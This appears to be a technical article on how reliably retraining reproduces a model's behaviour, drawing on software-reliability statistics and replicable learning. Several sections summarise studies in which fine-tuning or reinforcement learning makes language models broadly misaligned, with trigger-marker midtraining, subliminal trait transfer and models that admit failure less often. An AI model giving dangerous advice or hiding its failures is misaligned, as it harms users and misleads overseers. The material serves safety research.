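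That figure describes one fine-tuned model, so it cannot show how often another run would go the same way. The training here also teaches bad behaviour in one area, whereas in the training where the habit of admitting failure drifted, the reward did not depend on that habit. A developer now wants to know whether and when the bad behaviour will spread to other areas.

### How much depends on the starting model

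O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous financial, medical or sporting advice. They measured narrow misalignment with 280 new questions of the same kind, and broad misalignment with six other tests, including one in which they asked the model 300 times what its goals are. Models without special preparation gave misaligned answers 49 per cent of the time on the narrow test and 41 per cent on the broad ones.

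The researchers then tried to stop the spread by getting the model to associate the bad advice with an invented marker in the prompt. They first midtrained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave when the marker appears but behave normally otherwise. They included the marker in the prompts during the bad-advice training and left it out of the main tests. With the most varied set of documents, narrow misalignment fell to 21 per cent and broad misalignment to 17 per cent.

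The same method had no consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broad misalignment but hardly changed narrow misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the method on the 120-billion model, so its settings may not suit the others. A developer who claims that this midtraining prevents the spread must therefore include the starting model among the fixed facts.

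The error bars on these results come from five versions of the bad-advice data, with the answers written in ordinary prose, German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse. They therefore combine the effect of style with chance variation between training runs.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives some reason to expect consistency when the starting model stays the same. The researchers varied the learning schedule to look for a different solution, but found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. A model's internal activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning also partly predicted its later alignment scores, so some of the outcome seems to be present in the starting model. However, the search over schedules may have missed better-behaved solutions.

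### When misalignment begins

Reinforcement learning gave much less regular results. O'Brien and colleagues had the model write eight answers to each risky question and used another language model to score how dangerous each answer was. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made the model more likely to give the more dangerous answers. After 2,000 steps without a countermeasure, misalignment was near its maximum on both the narrow and the broad tests.

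Runs of the same model with different seeds could begin this rise several hundred steps apart, and some did not begin it within the 2,000 steps.

One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model happens to write. Suppose a model gives a truly dangerous answer once in 50,000 attempts, and misalignment starts to grow after the first one. Each training step uses 64 answers, so the average wait is about 780 steps. The chance is the same at every step, so two runs would start about 780 steps apart on average, and about 8 per cent of runs would not have started by step 2,000. The real process is more gradual because the scorer also rewards milder answers, but the results fit the general idea. Some runs used *inoculation prompting*, with prompts that told the model it was a dangerous assistant, and these models began giving risky advice earlier than the midtrained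 ones. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such wait because the bad answers are in the data from the first step.

Averaging over runs hides these jumps. In this invented example, run A becomes misaligned at step 600 and run B at step 1,100, while run C has not become misaligned by step 2,000.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
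| 1,400 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The average rate of misbehaviour across runs rises in stages and levels off at two thirds, but no single run produces a model that misbehaves in two answers out of three. A developer who trains one more model will probably get either a harmless one or a thoroughly misaligned one, which the average doesn't show. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the separate runs. In a second experiment, which also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, that skill improved steadily in every run, so its average was a fair summary.

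### "Not yet" and "never"

If a run is still harmless at step 2,000, we know only that misalignment starts later or not at all. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. A claim about retraining must state the length of training, because a run can be much more likely to stay harmless for 2,000 steps than for 4,000.

With the most varied set of midtraining documents, every reinforcement learning run stayed near zero misalignment when the marker was absent. Misalignment spread in at least one run with every other set of documents that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and in at least one run with inoculation prompting. The varied set is therefore the most promising, but the evidence is thin. The follow-up tests on this model cover three seeds. All three runs were harmless, which gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 63 per cent on the failure rate. If the chance of failure is the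 same at every step, the corresponding limit for runs of 4,000 steps is 86 per cent.

Testing the same model with the marker present helps to distinguish protection from slow learning. If the model misbehaves with the marker and behaves well without it, training has taught the bad behaviour and the midtraining has confined it to cases where the marker is present. If the model behaves well in both cases, training may not have taught the bad behaviour yet. In the second experiment, models midtrained on documents about baking had fairly low average misalignment, but within each run it was about the same with and without the marker, so the low average reflected slow learning rather than partial protection.

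The three runs that looked equally safe without the marker also differed when the researchers told each model that it was *not* in the mode named by the marker. One model was then misaligned on both the narrow and broad questions. Another still gave risky advice but was less misaligned on the broad questions. The third was less misaligned on both but still showed some misalignment. The main test had not distinguished these models, much as ordinary accuracy had not distinguished the BERT models that handled swapped sentences differently.

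Reliability estimates also depend on which runs are reported. In the second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues left out two inoculation-prompting runs, one because the model's ability to follow instructions collapsed and one because they had only half evaluated it. They later ran a replacement. Leaving out a collapsed run can make sense when comparing how well two methods confine misalignment, but a developer estimating the chance that the next run succeeds must count it as a failure.

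### Repeating only the last stage

Several of these experiments began with midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated only the fine-tuning at the end, so its repeats could miss differences that would appear if midtraining were repeated too.

Its main experiments use a fictional shipping office in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The researchers midtrained models on documents about a charter that gives priority to qualified crews with less recent work, whatever they charge. They taught the models to follow ordinary instructions, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. They then tested the models on assignments where the charter's choice was not the cheapest. One model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter in 90 per cent of these.

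When 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, were replaced with examples that favoured the cheaper crew, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The two versions of the model still answered questions about the charter in much the same way, so a developer who only chatted with them could have missed the change. Even if the original behaviour had been perfectly stable across seeds, it would not have been stable under this small change to the data.

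The repeats of the last stage used a 12-billion-parameter model and produced five sets of models, which all started from the same midtrained models. They therefore do not measure variation caused by randomness in the midtraining or the instruction training.

Repeating only the last stage of training leaves out the variation due to earlier stages, which can be larger. Suppose the last stage contributes a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the earlier stages contribute 8. If the two effects are independent, complete retrainings have a standard deviation of √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5 points, while repeats of the last stage show only 3. Adding more repeats makes the estimate of the 3 more precise but gives no information about the 8.

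The paper's control models give a rough idea of how much results might vary between complete retrainings. The researchers midtrained these models on different amounts of unrelated text, then fine-tuned them on the same assignments. The four 27-billion-parameter controls chose the charter's crew in 40, 32, 26 and 43 per cent of the conflicting cases, in order of increasing midtraining. The standard deviation is about 8 points, compared with roughly 1 point expected from sampling 3,000 independent decisions. Some of this variation may come from the different amounts of text rather than chance. Still, it suggests that chance could explain a gap of 10 or even 20 points between two single models, but not the fall from 90 to 13 per cent.

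O'Brien and colleagues tested the earlier stage more directly by midtraining a second 120-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text, using newly drawn documents of the same kind. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, the second model showed 26 per cent narrow and 19 per cent broad misalignment, similar to the first model's 21 and 17 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it was far less protected than the first. The researchers conclude that chance partly determines whether midtraining gives protection that survives reinforcement learning, though the new documents could also account for some of the difference. Either way, the harmless runs that started from the first midtrained model are poor evidence about what would happen if a developer repeated the whole process.

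### A fixed fact that decides the outcome

In some cases, something all the runs share matters more than the seed. One example is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers prompt a teacher model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on those numbers. There is no mention of cats in the sequences, but the student sometimes becomes fond of cats too, and shows it in answers to unrelated questions.

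Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes on when teacher and student share a starting model, and largely fails to when they do not. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change d to the starting weights w₀, rather than through a prompt. To a good approximation, its output on a given input differs from the starting model's by Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student also starts at w₀ and learns to match the teacher's output by gradient descent on the squared error, its first step is in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

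dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, or at worst has no effect in that direction. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference between its output and the teacher's has nothing to do with the trait, and the result no longer holds.

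Suppose a company trains each new assistant on text written by the previous one. If the previous assistant has an unwanted trait and both come from the same starting model, retraining with ten new seeds may produce the trait every time. The company could wrongly conclude that its data would produce the trait in any model. If it switches to a different starting model, the trait may disappear, along with any good trait that spread the same way. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a claim that the trait will pass on applies only while both the starting model and the fine-tuning method stay the same.

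### Comparing two training methods with one run each

In *Why2Speak*, the measure of dependence on reasoning changed sign between seeds. The paper also gives an idea of how many runs are needed to compare two training methods fairly.

Its models write out their reasoning, then decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The researchers wanted the decision to depend on that reasoning. To measure this, they cut the reasoning off halfway and counted how often the decision changed, then replaced all of it with neutral filler and counted again. The untrained model changed its decision in 27.7 per cent of cases after the cut and 40.3 per cent with filler. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is an estimate of how much the content of the first half matters.

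One reward function rewarded only correct decisions, while the other also rewarded dependence on the reasoning. Of the three runs with the first reward function, the one with a negative difference had a p-value of 0.0015, and the one with the largest positive difference had a p-value of 0.00000025. Each test covers only one trained model, so these results do not contradict each other.

A researcher who ran each reward only once could have seen any of nine pairs of results. The second reward is ahead in six of them, behind in two and level in one. Its average is 0.056 higher, but the standard error of that difference, based on the variation between runs, is about 0.055. Three runs per reward are therefore too few to show which is better. If the true difference and the spreads are close to these estimates, the researchers would need about 23 runs of each reward for an 80 per cent chance of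 detecting the difference.

The six runs are more informative about whether training lowers the measure. All of them ended below the untrained model's 0.126, including those trained with the bonus for depending on the reasoning. If training were equally likely to raise or lower the measure, and the runs were independent, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six ending below the starting value. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because all six comparisons use the same estimate for the untrained model, which may be too high.

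## Confidence in software that replaces an earlier version

Engineers who assess the software in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long faced a problem much like the one retraining poses. When a system with a good record changes, they must decide how much of their confidence in the old version carries over to the new one.

Testing the new version is often not enough to establish confidence in it. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because they would require an impractical amount of testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about requirements such as the one for civil airliners, which allows fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic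 failures per hour.

### What a spotless record can show

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor began with no useful opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of it running for a further t hours without failing is then

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who wants an even chance of 10^9 failure-free hours must therefore first observe 10^9, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine or 114 years on a thousand. A strong prior belief in the software's reliability would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on that belief, which needs its own justification.

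Finding and fixing faults tends to improve reliability more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the original by any amount.

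Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli object that this relies on the versions failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. Voting among retrained copies of a model has the same problem, because the copies share their training data.

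For a system that either succeeds or fails on each use, let p be the probability of failure. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a clean record unlikely, so we can reject every p for which that probability is below 0.05. The largest p that we cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence, and for large n it is close to 3/n. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The limit does not mean that p has a 95 per cent probability of being below it.

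### Counting whole training runs

For a retraining claim, each test is a complete training run, and a run fails if the resulting model's failure rate exceeds the tolerated ε. The formula then bounds δ, the share of runs that fail.

| Good runs, with no bad ones | Upper limit on the share of bad runs (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Checking one model is much cheaper than checking how reliably retraining produces a good one. If a model passes 149 randomly drawn prompts without failing, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on at most 2 per cent of such prompts. Being equally confident that at most 1 per cent of training runs are bad takes 299 runs, all of them good, which would cost about £30 million if each run costs £100,000. Feng and colleagues completed eight runs of their 32-billion-parameter model, and at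 the largest scale developers may be able to afford only one. With one good run, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that no more than 95 per cent of runs are bad.

The numbers in the table also assume that no run turns out bad. If one does, the developer needs 93 runs in total, rather than 59, to support the 5 per cent limit.

Recording each model's failure rate gives more information than recording only whether it passed. With 20 measured rates, a developer can estimate their mean and spread and calculate how often a run's failure rate would exceed ε. But this calculation depends on the shape of the distribution far from its centre, and 20 runs are too few to check whether one run in 100 behaves very differently from the rest.

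Past successful retrainings are limited evidence that the next one will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the method's success rate, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to five successful retrainings, this gives 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini regard such a figure as probably optimistic, because the formula assumes the new project is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects. A company that has changed its data and code each month has the same difficulty using last year's retrainings as evidence about the next.

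### Starting from beliefs one can defend

If tests alone cannot support a strong claim, the assessor needs other evidence, such as a formal analysis of the code or experience with a similar system. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses that evidence as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution. For example, an assessor may be reasonably sure that a failure rate is below 10^-4 but have no idea whether 10^-5 is twice as likely as 10^-6.

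In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the result from the prior that is worst for the claim.

Suppose an assessor has a confidence of 0.9 that a system's failure rate is at most 10^-4. The system needs a rate of at most 10^-3, and it has passed 1,000 independent tests. The worst prior follows from two choices:

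- The 0.9 must go on rates of at most 10^-4. Among these, a system with a rate of exactly 10^-4 is the least likely to pass the tests, so putting all of the 0.9 there gives the good systems the least credit.
- The other 0.1 can go anywhere above 10^-4. It counts against the claim only above 10^-3, and a system just above 10^-3 is the most likely of the unacceptable ones to pass, so the worst place is there.

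The confidence in the claim after the tests is therefore

0.9 × 0.9999^1,000 / (0.9 × 0.9999^1,000 + 0.1 × 0.999^1,000),

or about 0.957. No prior that fits the stated belief can give a lower figure. Reaching 0.99 would take about 2,660 clean tests.

Most of the 0.957 comes from the prior confidence of 0.9. If the assessor had started with a confidence of 0.5, the same tests would have raised it only to 0.71. Conservative inference keeps the assessor from adding unjustified detail to the prior belief, but it provides no check on whether the 0.9 was justified.

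Which prior gives the worst answer also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, treat each prior that fits the beliefs as a separate inference problem and look for the worst answer in the collection. Earlier work had mostly solved special cases, but Salako and Muhammad give an exact general solution for the probability that software will handle its next m uses correctly, whether or not it has already failed in testing.

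In the example, suppose the assessor wants to know whether the system will survive another 1,000 uses. The solution gives a probability of at least 0.88 that it will. The worst prior still puts probability 0.9 on a failure rate of 10^-4, but it now puts the remaining 0.1, the doubt, on a rate of about 8 × 10^-4, which the first claim would have accepted. The doubt lowers this probability most at an intermediate rate, because a system with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the tests, and one with a much lower rate would probably survive the next 1,000 uses as well.

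More failure-free tests can raise this probability only to about 0.905, the chance that a system with a failure rate of exactly 10^-4 completes 1,000 uses without failing. A worst-case analysis cannot rely on a lower rate because the assessor never expressed a belief in one. Dividing the belief into finer ranges helps, and as the ranges get finer, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

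### Tests that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each test gives fresh information. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the researchers examine what happens if the assessor has some doubt about that. They use a model with two unknowns: x, the probability of failure on a test, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n successes in a row is

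(1 − x) [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1).

If λ = x, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ = 1, it equals 1 − x for any number of tests, because every test has the same result as the first. The example of sound and unsound training data is a case of λ = 1, since every run on one dataset came out the same way.

A small doubt about whether the tests are independent can have a large effect. Suppose the same assessor as before, who has a confidence of 0.9 that the rate is at most 10^-4 when the required rate is 10^-3, also gives a probability of 0.01 to the tests being positively correlated. In the worst case, that 0.01 falls on a system with a rate just above the required one and λ = 1.

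| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 0.01 doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| 4,400 | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| 20,000 | over 0.999 | 0.924 |
| 50,000 | over 0.999 | 0.378 |

Confidence peaks at about 4,400 tests and then falls, even though the system never fails. A system with a failure rate of 10^-4 has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 50,000 independent tests, so that many passes without a failure begins to suggest that the testing is flawed. Salako and Zhao mention, as possible flaws, tests that are unrepresentatively easy and checking procedures that miss failures. In some of their scenarios, an assessor can justify more confidence after a few isolated failures than after none, because the failures show that the results do not all simply repeat the first.

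The fall is partly due to the worst-case method, which assumes that every good system has a rate of exactly 10^-4. If the assessor could also justify a confidence of 0.5 that the rate is at most 10^-6, the figure after 50,000 tests would be 0.98 instead of 0.378. An assessor who plans a very long test should therefore decide beforehand how good the system might be, as well as how good it needs to be.

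Tests of language models can easily be correlated in this way. A thousand prompts written from one template may all test the same behaviour, and a program that grades the answers may miss the same kind of failure every time.

### When a new version replaces an old one

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative inference to two systems that do the same job in the same environment. The old system has a track record, and the assessor believes the new one is at least as good. Regulators of medical devices and railways already rely on informal versions of this belief, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified it.

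They start from two statements. The first is that the old system's failure rate is at most p_A, with a remaining doubt of α. The second is that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, with confidence c. If both are true, the new system's rate is also at most p_A. Since the first is false with probability α and the second with probability 1 − c, both are true with probability at least

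c − α.

This result directly gives a claim about retraining, with ε = p_A and δ = 1 − c + α. If α = 0.01 and c = 0.9, then before any testing, the new system has a probability of at least 0.89 of meeting the old system's limit.

The remaining 0.11 can greatly raise the expected failure rate, because the stated beliefs put no bound on how often the new system fails if one of them is false. In the worst case it always fails, so the worst-case expected failure rate before testing is 1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A), provided that c is greater than α. With p_A = 0.001, that is about 0.11, more than a hundred times the old system's limit.

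Testing the new system quickly removes this extreme possibility.

| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate, c = 0.9 | Worst-case expected failure rate, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

After 1,000 clean tests, it hardly matters whether the assessor was 90 per cent or completely sure that the new system was no worse than the old one. But the result then stops improving at 0.001, however many more tests the new system passes. The assessor believes only that the old system's failure rate is at most 0.001 and that the new system's is no higher, so both rates could be exactly 0.001.

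To get below this floor, the assessor must be able to say that the old system's failure rate may have been well below 0.001. One way is to assign some probability to the old system having had no faults. With a probability of 0.5 and c = 0.9, the worst-case rate after 10,000 clean tests falls from 0.001 to 0.000037. Assigning such a probability can be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but Salako and Zhao point out that nobody can expect the machine-learned software in an autonomous vehicle to be free of faults.

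The assessor may instead have a complete distribution for the old system's failure rate. The floor is then the value that this rate falls below with probability 1 − c. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's expected rate is about 0.001. If c = 0.9, no number of tests can bring the worst-case rate below about 0.0001. If c = 0.99, the floor is about 0.00001, and if c = 1, there is no floor. Reducing the doubt about the replacement (1 − c) tenfold therefore allows a claim roughly ten times stronger.

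Doubt also accumulates over successive replacements. If each of ten updates has a 0.99 chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that the last is no worse than the original is at least 0.90, and it can be almost that low. A company that updates a model every month cannot keep relying on the first version's track record.

### Why the old distribution is too optimistic

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is optimistic once the new system starts passing tests, even though the prior gives the new system no credit for any improvement.

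Suppose the old system's failure rate may have been 0.01. A new system with the same rate would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 tests, so a clean record would rule out that rate. But if the new system has improved to a rate of 0.0002, it has about a 14 per cent chance of passing them all. A moderate improvement can therefore make a mediocre system harder to detect, and using the old system's distribution of possible failure rates for the new one ignores this possibility.

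The error grows with the amount of testing. In an example that assumes complete certainty that the new system is no worse than the old one, the worst-case expected rate after 100,000 tests without a failure is 2.6 × 10^-5. Using the old distribution gives about 0.9 × 10^-5, roughly a third as much.

The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. Littlewood and colleagues cite the inertial platform from the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 in the mistaken belief that the new conditions would be no more demanding. A developer who retrains a model and releases it to new users needs to believe both that the model is no worse and that the new users' requests are no harder.

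### Can a retrained network be "no worse than before"?

Littlewood and colleagues suggest several reasons to believe that new software is no worse than the version it replaces. For example, a programmer may have fixed a known bug, or engineers may have added a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system. Retraining a neural network is different because it can change every weight at once.

If only the seed changes, a simple argument gives a value for c. The old and new models come from exchangeable runs, so before anyone has seen results from either, the new one has at least an even chance of being no worse. This argument fails once the developer has seen the old model's results, as is usually the case. If the old model was the best of five, a sixth run has only about a one in six chance of being no worse, ignoring ties. Even if the old model was the only one trained, a good record makes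 it less likely that the new one will match it.

An even chance that a new model is no worse than the old one can still be useful, because "no worse" is stricter than most developers need. It excludes a model whose failure rate rises by even a millionth. The true accuracy of Jordan's image classifiers, for example, hardly varied between runs. A new run of his recipe is worse than the last about half the time, but it will almost certainly not make 10 per cent more errors. The developer can therefore replace "no worse" with "at most 10 per cent worse", use a value of c close to 1, and accept a floor 10 per cent higher.

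This change does not help with a behaviour that varies widely. Feng and colleagues trained 20 models by reinforcement learning, and half of them admitted failure less often than the model they started from. For that behaviour, c was about 0.5, and the models that got worse often got much worse. A developer therefore has to justify the belief separately for each behaviour.

Changes to the data are harder to defend. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small improvements can build trust in a product, but only if its designers keep the interactions between its parts simple and well understood. They cite evidence that even in conventional software, some large systems eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to do harm as good. Retraining has no comparable guarantee that a small change will have a small effect. In the fictional shipping office, changing 2 per cent of the fine-tuning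 examples made the model stop following the charter in most test cases.

Developers of neural networks have an advantage in testing, because they can often easily run the old and new models on the same thousands of inputs. If the old model has a 99 per cent chance of failing on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs, the new model's worst-case expected failure rate after 1,000 tests without a failure is about 0.0013, even with c = 0.5. A weak belief about the replacement is therefore enough for failures of about that frequency. The belief matters much more when failures are too rare or too dangerous to test for, and when the developer must make a claim about a model that does not exist yet. In the second case, with c = 0.5, the probability that the new model fails on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs may be as low as 0.49.

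A developer can also strengthen the belief by keeping part of the old system. Suppose a separate filter blocks dangerous answers, and the developer retrains only the model behind it. If the filter catches every answer of a certain kind, it will continue to do so for the new model. If it catches only most of them, the new model may produce more of the ones it misses, so the developer still has to test the two together. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) examine the replacement argument for autonomous vehicles, whose learned components inevitably raise these questions, in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*.

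A developer without such a safeguard could estimate c from earlier updates by counting how often the new version was no worse. If the updates are exchangeable and the developer starts with no opinion, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives c = 0.9 after eight successes out of eight, but c = 0.99 only after 98 out of 98, which would take more than eight years of monthly updates. The developer would also have to measure failure rates accurately enough to know which updates had succeeded. This is hardest for rare failures, where the replacement argument would be most useful.

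## Guarantees when the data are drawn afresh

Most of the repeated runs described so far used the same data each time, but a company that retrains a model every month usually does so because it has new data. Two proposed guarantees cover this case. Replicable learning requires a training algorithm to return the same model from two different samples. Process evaluation runs the whole training program in many simulated worlds and counts how often the resulting model fails.

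### The same output from different samples

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call a learning algorithm A ρ-replicable if

P(A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)) ≥ 1 − ρ.

S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from the same source of data, and r is the string of random numbers that the algorithm uses. Both runs use the same r. (The paper's own word is "reproducible", but its authors have since switched to "replicable" to match standard terminology.)

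This reverses the usual seed experiment, which changes the seed and keeps the data. Here the seed and the source of the data belong to the fixed facts F, and the sample belongs to U. The two outputs must also be identical, which is much stricter than requiring similar behaviour. Two neural networks, for example, would have to match in every weight.

### Why the runs share their random numbers

Suppose an algorithm estimates a proportion, such as the share of customer messages that are complaints. Two samples will rarely give exactly the same estimate, so the algorithm has to round to return the same answer for both. Rounding to fixed intervals can still fail when the true share is on a boundary. For example, the algorithm might cut the scale at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and return the midpoint of the interval that contains the estimate. If the true share is 0.3, one sample may give 0.298,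 which rounds to 0.25, and another 0.303, which rounds to 0.35. More data doesn't help, because each estimate still has about an even chance of falling on either side of 0.3.

Impagliazzo and colleagues instead shift the whole grid by a random amount. The intervals are still 0.1 wide, but the cuts might now fall at 0.037, 0.137, 0.237 and so on. Two estimates round to different values only if a cut falls between them. If they are a distance d apart, this happens with probability d/0.1, so estimates at most 0.01 apart round to different values with probability at most 0.1. This bound holds wherever the true share lies, since no value is always next to a cut.

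Both runs have to use the same shift. If each used its own, their midpoints would come from different grids and would almost never match. A developer can easily share the shift by reusing r, which plays the role of the seed in ordinary training.

Better rounding would not remove the need for runs to share random numbers. Suppose an algorithm chose its own random numbers in each run and, for every true proportion, still returned one particular answer in 90 per cent of runs. If the answers are at all accurate, the most common answer for a proportion of 0.2 differs from that for 0.8, so it must change somewhere in between. But a tiny change in the true proportion hardly changes the samples, so it cannot replace one answer that appears in 90 per cent of runs with another. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) cites a proof that some other learning tasks also have no replicable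 algorithm without shared randomness.

A developer who only needs the two outputs to be close may not need shared randomness. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) shows that, under this weaker requirement, estimating an average does not require it, because two unrounded estimates are already close. Agnostic learning, in which the algorithm looks for nearly the best classifier in a set that may not contain a perfect one, still does.

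### What it costs

Rounding makes the answer less accurate. In the example, each estimate must be within 0.005 of the true share to guarantee that two of them are at most 0.01 apart. Rounding can then move an estimate by up to another 0.05, so the final answer may be off by up to 0.055.

The standard bound requires about 106,000 examples to give an estimate within 0.005 with 99 per cent confidence. A developer who did not need replicability and would accept an estimate within 0.055 would need only about 880. Replicability therefore requires 121 times as much data. The limit on the total probability that two runs disagree is also 0.12 rather than 0.1, because each run has a 1 per cent chance of missing its target.

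Reducing the disagreement between rounded estimates to 0.01 on the same grid would require estimates ten times as precise, and so a hundred times as much data. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because for a given accuracy, the data needed to estimate a proportion replicably must grow roughly as 1/ρ².

### From one tested model to the next

Replicability would let a developer use tests of one model as evidence about the next. Suppose ρ, the maximum probability that two runs produce different models, is 0.05, and a new model has an even chance of being good before testing. The probability that the first model is good and the next is bad is at most 0.05, because the two models would have to differ. If the first is good, the probability that the next is bad is therefore at most 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent. Without such a guarantee, one good run supports only an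 upper limit of 95 per cent on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence.

The guarantee is an average over seeds, so the developer should choose the seed at random and keep it. With ρ = 0.01, at least 90 per cent of seeds have an output that appears in at least 90 per cent of runs with that seed, but the remaining seeds could be very unstable. The most common output can also differ between seeds, so the definition does not guarantee that the model will stay the same if the developer changes both the seed and the data.

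The new data must also come from the same source as the old. If the true share of complaints rises by 0.02 between two months, the estimates may be 0.03 apart, and the limit on disagreement in the rounding example rises from 10 to 30 per cent. If a company's customers change from month to month, the guarantee covers only the differences caused by chance in which customers write in.

A replicable algorithm can also return the same bad model every time. For example, if doctors keep marking skin lesions with surgical ink, fresh photographs will also contain the ink, and the algorithm may well return another classifier that relies on it. The developer needs separate evidence that the model is good, and a guarantee of accuracy on photographs with ink is not enough.

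### Replicable reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes replicability harder because the model's actions determine which data it learns from. A small early difference can lead two runs to explore different situations and so learn from different data. Replicability requires both runs to produce the same *policy*, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state.

Most of the theory covers problems small enough to list every state. For S states and A actions, the replicable algorithm in *From Generative to Episodic* (Hopkins, Liu and colleagues, 2025) needs an amount of data that grows as S²A/ρ², compared with SA for ordinary learning. Both figures leave out the length of the task, the required accuracy and some slowly growing factors. With 1,000 states and ρ = 0.1, replicability therefore multiplies the data needed by roughly 100,000. Hopkins and colleagues also prove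 that the data needed by any replicable algorithm must grow at least as fast as S², so a better algorithm could not avoid most of this increase.

These results are far from covering a language model. If a state is the text so far and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible states after ten tokens.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid listing the states. They assume that each combination of state and action already has a set of numerical features, and that the rewards and next-state probabilities are linear functions of those features. Their algorithm estimates the unknown coefficients by ridge regression and rounds them on a randomly shifted grid. Ridge regression has a single best solution, so two runs with enough data produce nearly the same coefficients, which rounding can make equal.

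For an algorithm that must explore for itself, the proof requires an amount of data that contains the factor d^56, where d is the number of features. With ten features, that factor alone is 10^56. The experiments needed far less data. When learning to balance a pole on a moving cart from recorded data, 100 runs could reach identical weights with only a fraction of the dataset.

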